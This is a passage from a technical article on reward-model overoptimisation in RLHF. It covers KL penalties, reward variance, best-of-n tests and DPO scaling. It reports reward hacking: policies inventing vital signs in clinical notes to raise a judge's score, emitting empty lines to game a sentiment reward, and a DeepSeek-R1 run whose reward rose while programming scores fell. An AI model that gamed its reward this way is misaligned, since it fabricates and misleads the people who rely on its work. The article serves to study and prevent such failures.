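Labelling more outputs from the reference policy is also an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose the 1% is spread evenly over 100 bad outputs, and each label corrects only the score of the output labelled. After 10,000 random labels, about 37 bad outputs would still be unlabelled. Optimisation would then concentrate on those 37, and the half-bad point would move only from 4.6 to 5.6. Labelling all 100 would take about 52,000 random draws on average. This is a pessimistic case, since a real reward model can learn from one bad output to recognise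 similar ones.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the idea on trivia questions for which the user had stated a wrong answer. They allowed a language model only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the tilted policy exactly. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user, was also the judge that supplied the preference reward. At s = 4, the tilted policy was wrong 37.7% of the time. Replacing the judge's scores with correct ones on 256 answers sampled from the starting model still left the error above 33%, because about 97% of those answers were correct. The experiment confirms the arithmetic for a fault that the researchers introduced themselves, and it involved no training.

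Their second experiment did involve training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, so the model could raise a note's score by inventing them. Only 1.6% of the starting model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's scoring instructions using eight labelled notes from the starting model. At a rate of 1.6%, a sample of eight has about an 88% chance of containing no notes with that many invented vital signs.

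After training against the revised judge, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8%. The average quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.563, while the original judge's completeness score rose. The ratings came from a stronger language model, not physicians, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The rise in fabrication is easier to trust than the ratings because anyone can check an invented measurement against the conversation.

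### Why held-out accuracy is a weak test

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the output the rater chose. Lambert and Calandra report that accuracy usually peaks at 60% to 75% for human preference data.

Held-out labels normally come from the same raters as the training labels. If those raters favour agreement, a reward model gains accuracy by favouring it too, and if they judge only tone, accuracy measures only how well the model predicts their judgements of tone.

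The held-out outputs also differ from what the trained policy will produce. In the rare-bad-output model, only 2% of random pairs from the reference policy contain one good and one bad output. In the remaining pairs, the two outputs tie on both rewards, so accuracy is 98% if ties count as agreement. At the half-bad point, the same reward model is only 50% accurate on pairs from the policy being trained.

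Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this distance affects the speed of training. Razin and colleagues measure it with reward variance, the variance of the preference reward over the policy's outputs for one prompt. A reward model can rank all outputs perfectly but give nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to produce, which makes the training gradient very small. They prove that the time needed to raise the task reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer.

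In their main experiment, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of labelled pairs. The pairs came from either the policy being trained, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, or UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' outputs. A separate reward model served as the gold reward. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward that kept its ranking but had lower variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

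| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

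Training on the compressed gold reward raised the true gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even raised it more than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule.

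The two accuracy columns are more useful for detecting overoptimisation. The reward model trained without any pairs from the policy had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five and the lowest accuracy on the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits faults in the reward. Developers who can run only one accuracy test should therefore run it on their own policy's outputs.

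A reward model can have high variance and still be unsafe to train on. In a second experiment, with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy and raised the preference reward the most. However, it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. Variance affects how quickly the policy changes, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how the two rewards are related. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy, so a single leaderboard isn't enough to choose one for every project.

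An earlier result had already cast doubt on accuracy as a way to choose a reward model. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of reward-model training. For relevance, factuality and completeness, moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues suggested that overfitting was the cause but left a proper test to later work. Reward variance is at best a partial explanation, because the reward model that produced the best policy for factuality gave less variable rewards than the most accurate one.

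The experiment used a single dataset. Other reward models, with accuracies between 70% and 78%, scored the final answers, so some of the apparent advantage may reflect their errors. The result suggests that a reward model should not be chosen by accuracy alone, but it gives no reason to prefer an inaccurate one.

### Low error and high regret

Regret is the difference in expected task reward between a good comparison policy and the policy that a method actually produces. A low average error would be reassuring if it guaranteed low regret, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it does not. The missing condition is coverage, which they measure for a comparison policy π* by

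C = E_π*[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ]

A large C means poor coverage. If the comparison policy always gives one particular output, and the reference policy gives that output 1% of the time, C is 100. Huang and colleagues show that for any method that relies on the reference policy and an imperfect reward model, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ · √( C · MSE )

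With a mean squared error of 0.04 and C = 100, the regret is at least 0.5, which is half the range if the task reward lies between 0 and 1. The average error is small because it gives little weight to outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, and these may include both the best and the worst outputs.

A small error on pairs does not rule out large regret. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a construction in which all outputs in a small region receive the same top score. The method has no basis for choosing among them, and the true value lies in the part of the region that it selects least. Few random pairs involve the region, so the pairwise error stays small even though the regret is large. The proof allows unbounded rewards.

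Both results rule out a general guarantee based only on average error or accuracy under the reference policy. They describe worst cases chosen to defeat the method, so they do not predict the regret of an ordinary reward model.

### A test with task labels and best-of-n sampling

A better test compares the reward model's scores with labels of task success, especially for the highest-scoring outputs. Developers can start by sampling several outputs from the reference policy for each of a few hundred training prompts, scoring them with the reward model, and labelling each as a success or failure. The labels should come from a more reliable check than the original preference judgements, such as running the code or asking an expert. If the same raters label the outputs and repeat their mistakes, the two rewards will appear to agree.

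With these labels, developers can estimate the covariance of the two rewards on each prompt, then average the covariances over prompts to get the initial slope of task success. Counting the prompts with negative covariance would ignore how large the covariances are. If a prompt's sampled outputs all succeed or all fail, its estimated covariance is zero, so the test needs some prompts of intermediate difficulty.

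The next step is to compare the top scores of successes and failures. Averaging exp(s · r) over each group, at the planned value of s, shows which group stronger optimisation will favour on that prompt. Reading the highest-scoring outputs also helps, since a rare error such as D in the earlier four-output example may hardly affect the mean scores.

Best-of-n sampling can then serve as a rehearsal for training. It shifts probability towards high scores in a known way. If U is the share of reference outputs that score no higher than a given output, best-of-n multiplies that output's probability by n · U^(n − 1), as long as there are no ties. With n = 64, the top 1% of outputs supply 47% of the selected ones. In the four-output example, the selected output is correct if the sample contains A or B but not D, which has a probability of 0.98^n − 0.38^n:

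| n | Task success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 64 | 27% |

The test should cover a range of n, because stopping at n = 4 would give a misleadingly good result. Huang and colleagues observed the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the preference reward kept rising as n grew but the accuracy of the selected answers rose and then fell. They also prove that the regret of best-of-n can grow in proportion to √n.

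The rehearsal finds bad outputs with few human labels. Suppose the developers draw 64 outputs for each of 100 prompts in the rare-bad-output model. The reward model scores all 6,400, but people need to label only the 100 selected outputs, about 47 of which will be bad. If people instead labelled 100 ordinary samples from the reference policy, they would expect to find one bad output.

Even so, this test covers only a limited distance from the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling diverges from that policy by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 nats for n = 64. Reaching the 9 nats in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments would take an n of about 22,000. A test with 64 samples can easily miss an error that first matters at that distance.

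Best-of-n also depends only on the order of the scores. Raising D's score from 2 to 20 wouldn't change the table above, but it would make D dominate the tilted policy even at s = 1. For the same reason, the rehearsal can't detect low reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, so their compressed gold reward would pass the rehearsal, but a policy would learn slowly from it. Developers should therefore report the reward variance alongside the results, and repeat the whole test if they change the starting model.

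Finally, every output in the rehearsal comes from the reference policy. Training can combine features that appear only separately in the reference policy's outputs, such as a confident tone and an invented source. If the sample doesn't include the combination, the developers have no score or task label for it until a later checkpoint produces it.

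## Setting the strength of the KL penalty

The penalty weight β limits how far training moves the policy from the reference policy. Tests on the reference policy's outputs can't show how far it can safely move. The policy hardly improves if β is large and may overoptimise if β is small. No formula gives the best β for a new project, but measurements of how the policy performs between these extremes narrow the search.

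### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues published the first systematic measurements in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 series. They trained preference reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from the gold reward described earlier. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the divergence kept growing.

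They plotted the gold reward against d = √KL. By the earlier approximations for small s, the task reward at first changes in proportion to d. One formula for each method fitted R, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but here β is the penalty weight.) Increasing a makes the initial rise faster, and increasing b makes the peak earlier and lower. The value of b decreased smoothly as reward model size increased. For reinforcement learning, the fits could use the same value of a for every size of reward model.

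Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula still predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. The alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another fitted constant.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling,

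a − 2b · d = 0, so d* = a / (2b) and R* = a² / (4b)

The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice d*. Since KL is d², this happens at 4 times the peak KL. For reinforcement learning,

a − b · log d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1) and R* = b · d*

Here the gain returns to zero when log d = a/b. At that point d is e times d*, and the KL is about 7.4 times its value where the gain peaks. Beyond that point, the formula predicts a policy worse than the one training started from.

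Dividing R by R* removes both constants, so the following percentages apply to any reward model that fits the formulas:

| KL divided by peak KL | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the peak, so an approximate choice is good enough. Stopping at half the KL where a curve peaks also gives a value closer to the maximum than continuing to twice that KL.

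The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave erratically. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers selected by a reward model of 12 million parameters:

| n | Selected answer | Preference reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
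| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold reward falls and then recovers. It is itself a learned model, and it gives a higher score to the pothole than to the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, and it overoptimised at a higher KL. A developer who finds that best-of-n sampling peaks at 2 nats therefore can't conclude that reinforcement learning will peak there. The two methods looked more similar when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the preference reward. The preference reward at the best-of-n peak is thus a better guide than the KL to where reinforcement learning may start to overoptimise, although reinforcement learning went on to reach a higher gold reward.

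### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of PPO runs, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner, at a lower value. Stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have produced the same gold reward.

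The penalty raised the preference reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the preference reward and the task reward. This agrees with the theory, in which the tilted policy has the highest possible preference reward for its divergence.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of the divergence even when β is zero. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

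If the finding holds in a new project, checkpoints from one weakly penalised run give much of the information that a sweep over β would. A penalty is still useful in practice because a run with a suitable β settles near a given KL divergence, while an unpenalised run passes through it and someone has to stop the run in time.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the number of comparisons affects results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones didn't.

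Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law that combines data and divergence. If the labels cover M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from the reference policy, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min( log M, K )

They derive it from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt. The gain of any policy is then at most

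σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. With normally distributed rewards, a policy that moves K nats can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the gold reward. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels contain no information about the rest. The policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM, which averages at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy whose gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large.

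The recommended K grows in proportion to log(pM). With p = 0.01, the data limit is 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore less than doubles the largest possible gain, from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. Because p is hard to measure in a real project, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one. For example, collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats.

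To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and preference reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each one to score 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached over a range of n. They also computed tilted policies by reweighting the sampled responses.

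For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain under best-of-n sampling, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger reward models with noiseless labels. With noisy labels, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model. With ten data points per fit, these results are good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

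Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so the effect of dataset size also includes the effect of more varied prompts. They trained no policy, and their best-of-n experiments stop at a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

The experiments also provide little support for the warning that a larger K causes overoptimisation. The fits describe the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues plot the gold reward for four dataset sizes but don't quantify how far it fell after the peak. The theorem doesn't predict a fall either. In their construction, the preference reward is the expected gold reward given the labels, so divergence beyond the data limit brings no benefit but does no harm. A real reward model can give high scores to bad responses, and the size of the fall depends on those errors.

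### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A low KL divergence limits how often the policy can produce outputs that were rare under the reference policy, but not how high the reward model scores them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the lack of a limit on scores can make the KL penalty useless.

The preference reward equals the task reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c. If the error makes the preference reward heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average preference reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

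Suppose a reference output scores above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy could behave like the reference policy except that, with probability 10/t, it produces one of the outputs that score above t. Its average preference reward would be about 15 higher than the reference policy's at each of the thresholds below.

| Threshold t | Share of extreme outputs | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
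| 100 | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, 99.999% of the outputs are ordinary, so the task reward is almost unchanged, while the preference reward has risen as much as in the first row. The divergence is roughly the share of extreme outputs times the logarithm of the factor by which they have become more common. That logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence falls as the share shrinks. With a normal distribution, the logarithm grows as t², and the same strategy requires a larger divergence as t rises.

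In the heavy-tailed case, the normaliser Z(s) is infinite for every positive s, so the KL-regularised objective has no maximum at any β. Raising β therefore can't solve the problem, and neither can a fixed limit on the divergence. Kwa and colleagues think the task reward would probably end up close to its starting value under such a limit, because making rare errors more extreme adds less divergence than improving ordinary outputs. They do not prove this, and real training might never find the extreme outputs. Capping the preference reward removes the heavy tail.

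Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 outputs from a Llama 2 chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The larger reward model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were ambiguous, but a sensible policy rarely produces such text.

A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. But the chat model gave that sequence a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing it just 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search did not cover every sequence, so some may score higher.

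Light tails prevent this failure, but the task reward can still fall if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed in this way. Even an error that averages zero at every quality level can cause a fall. In one of their examples, the error can be large for mediocre outputs but is zero for very good and very bad ones. Strong selection then favours mediocre outputs whose errors happen to be large and positive, and the average task reward returns to its starting value.

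### Reference policies that imitate people

The KL penalty keeps the policy near π_ref, but π_ref is usually a model trained to imitate human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy close to π_ref may be far from the people π_ref imitates. Suppose a person would never take some action, but π_ref gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because the training data don't rule it out. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from π_ref but an infinite divergence from the person.

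Their main theorem shows that this problem is worse for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of human behaviour and favours shorter ones. One such explanation is that people behave as observed until some new event occurs, then switch to maximising the reward. No data from before the event contradict this explanation, and its description is only slightly longer than that of the ordinary one, so the imitator gives it a small but nonzero weight. If this weight is 2⁻²⁰ relative to the ordinary explanation, a policy that makes the switch adds only about 14 nats of KL divergence, however long it continues to maximise the reward.

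The bound depends on the length of the description, not the length of the episode. More training data helps only by making the simplest event not yet seen harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an uncomputable ideal, and it matters only where near-maximal reward is itself undesirable.

Cohen and colleagues examined part of the argument in a real model. The base version of Mixtral, without chat training, served as the reference policy and also generated a student's lines in a conversation. The fine-tuned policy generated the teacher's lines and earned a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. They built the fine-tuned policy so that its total divergence from the reference policy over a 256-token episode could not exceed a fixed budget.

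With 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy learned to leave the teacher's lines empty, and the student's lines became empty too. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty lines. Once those were in the transcript, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more empty lines, so they added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction but produced empty lines less reliably.

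A language model, GPT-3.5, then judged pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | Second judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference policy | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against the reference policy | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 82.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Since the natural log of 22,000 is about 10, they conclude that the 10-nat policy is probably more than 10 nats from real human behaviour. The experiment confirms that a policy can learn a simple, undesirable habit within a modest KL budget. However, it used a crude reward and a single reference model, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat policies because it had learned too little.

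When reporting divergence, developers should also count the total over the output, as Cohen and colleagues advise, rather than the average per token. The average can make divergence seem negligible, since 20 nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.1 nats per token. Lower divergence per token also did not mean more normal behaviour. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes without changing the total budget, empty lines became more frequent under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat one.

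### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known, starts from the formula for the tilted policy. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss that contains only the two policies:

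loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_chosen) / π_ref(y_chosen) ) − β · log( π(y_rejected) / π_ref(y_rejected) ) )

Training can minimise this loss on labelled pairs without sampling new outputs. β has the same meaning as before, but the loss constrains only the labelled outputs, so many policies that behave differently on other outputs can fit the labels equally well.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They used seven values of β and three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate stood in for the task reward.

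The win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. At weaker penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. Testing only the final checkpoints would have underestimated how well the models could perform at weaker penalties.

Model size mattered more in the DPO experiments than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. The 1-billion-parameter model diverged much further than larger models at the same β and overoptimised almost immediately. This is probably because one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a smaller network also learns a worse reward. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

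Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which they had proposed for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well, so the evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether training statistics could identify the best policy. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted the win rate no better. Developers therefore have to generate outputs and evaluate them to choose β.

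### The cost of too strong a penalty

Most of these experiments concern weak penalties, but an excessive penalty also has a cost. The exact optimum in the earlier four-output example, whose reference policy succeeds 60% of the time, gives a sense of its size:

| β | KL (nats) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 69% |
| 0.33 | 1.94 | 44% |

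The best β here is about 0.92. Roughly doubling it lowers success by 6 percentage points, and roughly halving it lowers success by 11. At β = 10, the developers would pay for the labels and training but gain only 3 points. They could wrongly conclude that the preference reward is useless, even though it raises success by 20 points at a suitable β.

Real training can fail more abruptly. Before building the fixed budget, Cohen and colleagues tried an ordinary penalty on every token. Once the policy found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised it far enough to prevent this, the policy "never gets off the ground". They struggled to find a useful value in between. Their account is brief and concerns one unusual task, but it is a reason to test intermediate values before giving up on a reward.

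A tight penalty may also affect what the policy learns. Rafailov and colleagues found that, at every model size, output length alone predicted more of the DPO reward when the divergence was small. From this correlation, they hypothesise that a policy with little room to change relies more on simple features of the preferred outputs. If so, a stronger penalty reduces the total change, but a larger share of that change may be superficial.

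Even so, when the evidence doesn't distinguish between two values of β, the larger one is usually safer. At worst, too strong a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, while too weak a penalty can make it worse than the reference.

### A procedure for choosing β

The developers need prompts that have a trustworthy task reward and were not used to train the reward model or the policy. They should divide these into a selection set, for comparing checkpoints, and a final set that they use only once.

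They then need a range of β. The right range depends on the scale of the preference reward, so the developers should measure its standard deviation over the reference policy's outputs to the same prompt. From the earlier approximation that KL is about s² · Var(r) / 2, a run aiming at K nats needs roughly

β = SD(r) / √(2K)

This is exact for the tilted policy if the scores are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 1, β values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give KL divergences of 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 nats. Halving β quadruples the divergence, so any peak in this range is within a factor of two of one of the four KL values. By Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the run nearest the peak then loses at most about 8% of the maximum gain.

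The same formula gives the change in β for extra data. Ten times as many comparisons may justify raising the KL divergence from 8 to 10.3 nats, which lowers β by only about 12%.

Before training, the developers can rule out unworkable values of β by applying the earlier reweighting estimate to each one. With 64 outputs per prompt, the reweighted policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed log 64, or about 4.2 nats, so the estimate doesn't cover the weakest penalties in the example. If it predicts a decline even at the largest β, the developers should examine the reward before training.

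The training code should save checkpoints throughout each run and log each output's KL divergence, summed over its tokens. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, the KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so checkpoints at equal intervals were roughly evenly spaced in d, the square root of the KL. Every run should use the same KL estimator in the same place. Some implementations, such as Ziegler and colleagues', adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, in which case developers can sweep the target instead of β.

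The next step is to plot the task reward of every checkpoint against its measured divergence, including the reference policy at zero divergence. If the runs fall on one curve, the penalty is acting like early stopping, and trying more values of β is unlikely to help. If they fall on different curves, the developers should choose both a run and a stopping point. If the best checkpoint comes from the largest or smallest β tested, they should extend the range in that direction.

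Sampling error complicates the choice. With 500 prompts and a success rate near 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If 20 checkpoints were all equally good and had independent errors, the best would appear nearly 4 points better than it was. The developers should therefore take the checkpoint with the lowest divergence among those they can't distinguish from the best, and evaluate it once on the final set. If it doesn't beat the reference policy, they should keep the reference policy.

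They should also check where the gain in preference reward came from. If the top 1% of outputs account for most of it, the reward may have a heavy tail, and a small average divergence shouldn't reassure them. Simple repeated patterns, such as empty or unusually long answers, are another warning sign, because they can persist after a single small KL penalty. Reading the highest-scoring outputs alongside a random sample will usually reveal both problems.

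The chosen β is specific to the reward model, reference policy and task. For example, the divergence accumulates over more tokens when outputs are longer. If any of these factors changes, the developers can start from the divergence that worked before, recompute β from the new standard deviation of the reward, and test one higher and one lower value.

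## Finding out why task success fell during a run

Task success can fall during a run even when the reward passed its tests and β seemed reasonable. The preference reward may give higher scores to outputs that fail the task, so optimising it makes failure more likely. Correcting the reward model's scores can remove this conflict. Success may also fall as a side effect of training when the preference reward doesn't depend on task success, and this can happen even if every score matches what the raters wanted.

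### Neglect at the exact optimum

Suppose that, for one prompt, the preference reward r and the task reward t are independent under the reference policy, so an output's score gives no information about whether it succeeds. The average of t · exp(s · r) is then the product of the two separate averages, and

E_s[t] = E_ref[t] · E_ref[exp(s · r)] / Z(s) = E_ref[t]

because Z(s) is the average of exp(s · r). The tilted policy therefore has the same task success at every s. If success falls in a real run, the exact solution of the objective isn't responsible. Training may have missed that solution, or a change learned on one prompt may have carried over to another through shared parameters. Success may also have fallen on prompts outside the training set, where the code never measured the KL divergence.

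Independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance. Suppose half the outputs are correct. The correct ones all score 1, and the wrong ones score 0 or 2 equally often. Both groups average 1, so the covariance is zero. But at s = 2, exp(s · r) averages 7.4 over the correct outputs and 27.8 over the wrong ones, and success falls from 50% to 21%. So a single covariance near zero at the start of a run doesn't prove neglect.

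The distinction depends on the policy's outputs, not on the instructions given to the raters. The earlier example of warm and blunt answers is therefore a conflict, even though no rater was considering correctness.

### How training can lower success under neglect

Reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from a few outputs per prompt. Even if score and correctness are unrelated overall, correct outputs in a small sample will by chance score higher than incorrect ones on some prompts and lower on others. This noise raises and lowers the log-odds of success equally often, but the effects don't cancel in the success rate. Suppose every prompt starts at 90% success, and noise raises the log-odds by 2 on half the prompts and lowers them by 2 on the rest. Success becomes 98.5% on the first half and 55% on the second, an average of 77%. From a starting rate of 10%, the same noise would raise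 average success to 23%. Noisy training is therefore more likely to hurt a model that is already good at the task. The KL penalty resists this drift, and larger batches or a lower learning rate should reduce it.

Training on one kind of prompt can lower success on another, even without any noise. Suppose one shared parameter controls how often the model gives short replies to both chat and coding prompts, and the model starts by giving them 50% of the time. On chat prompts, short and long replies succeed equally often, but short ones score one point higher. On coding prompts, which the run doesn't include, short programs pass their tests 20% of the time and long ones 60%.

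| | Before training | After training at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies, all prompts | 50% | 88% |
| Success on chat prompts | 80% | 80% |
| Success on coding prompts | 40% | 25% |
| KL on chat prompts (nats) | 0 | 0.33 |

The policy is exactly optimal for the chat prompts. A developer who evaluated only those would see a rising preference reward, a modest KL divergence and steady task success.

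### A rising helpfulness reward and falling programming scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run of a reasoning model in which the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, declined. DeepSeek-AI classed this as reward hacking, which can happen when the helpfulness reward model has systematic biases or inaccuracies. The policy can then learn responses that score well but aren't what people prefer.

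DeepSeek-AI trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared in place of human raters. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek-AI kept only pairs with a clear average difference. To limit bias towards long answers, DeepSeek-AI kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. During training, the helpfulness reward applied only to the final summary of a response, not to the reasoning before it.

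These precautions address known biases in judging, but all the comparison prompts were non-reasoning questions, so the labels contained no direct information about whether a program passes its tests. The reward model may have scored failing programs higher than passing ones, which would be a conflict. Or training for helpfulness on general questions may have changed how the model wrote programs, which would be neglect. DeepSeek-AI's account of the failure doesn't compare the scores of passing and failing programs, so it doesn't show which happened.

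DeepSeek-AI responded by using the preference rewards only briefly. It added them, along with general instruction data, for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement-learning stage. For mathematics, programming and logic, the stage used rewards from rule-based checks of the answer. Using preference rewards for fewer steps limits the damage from either cause, much as early stopping does.

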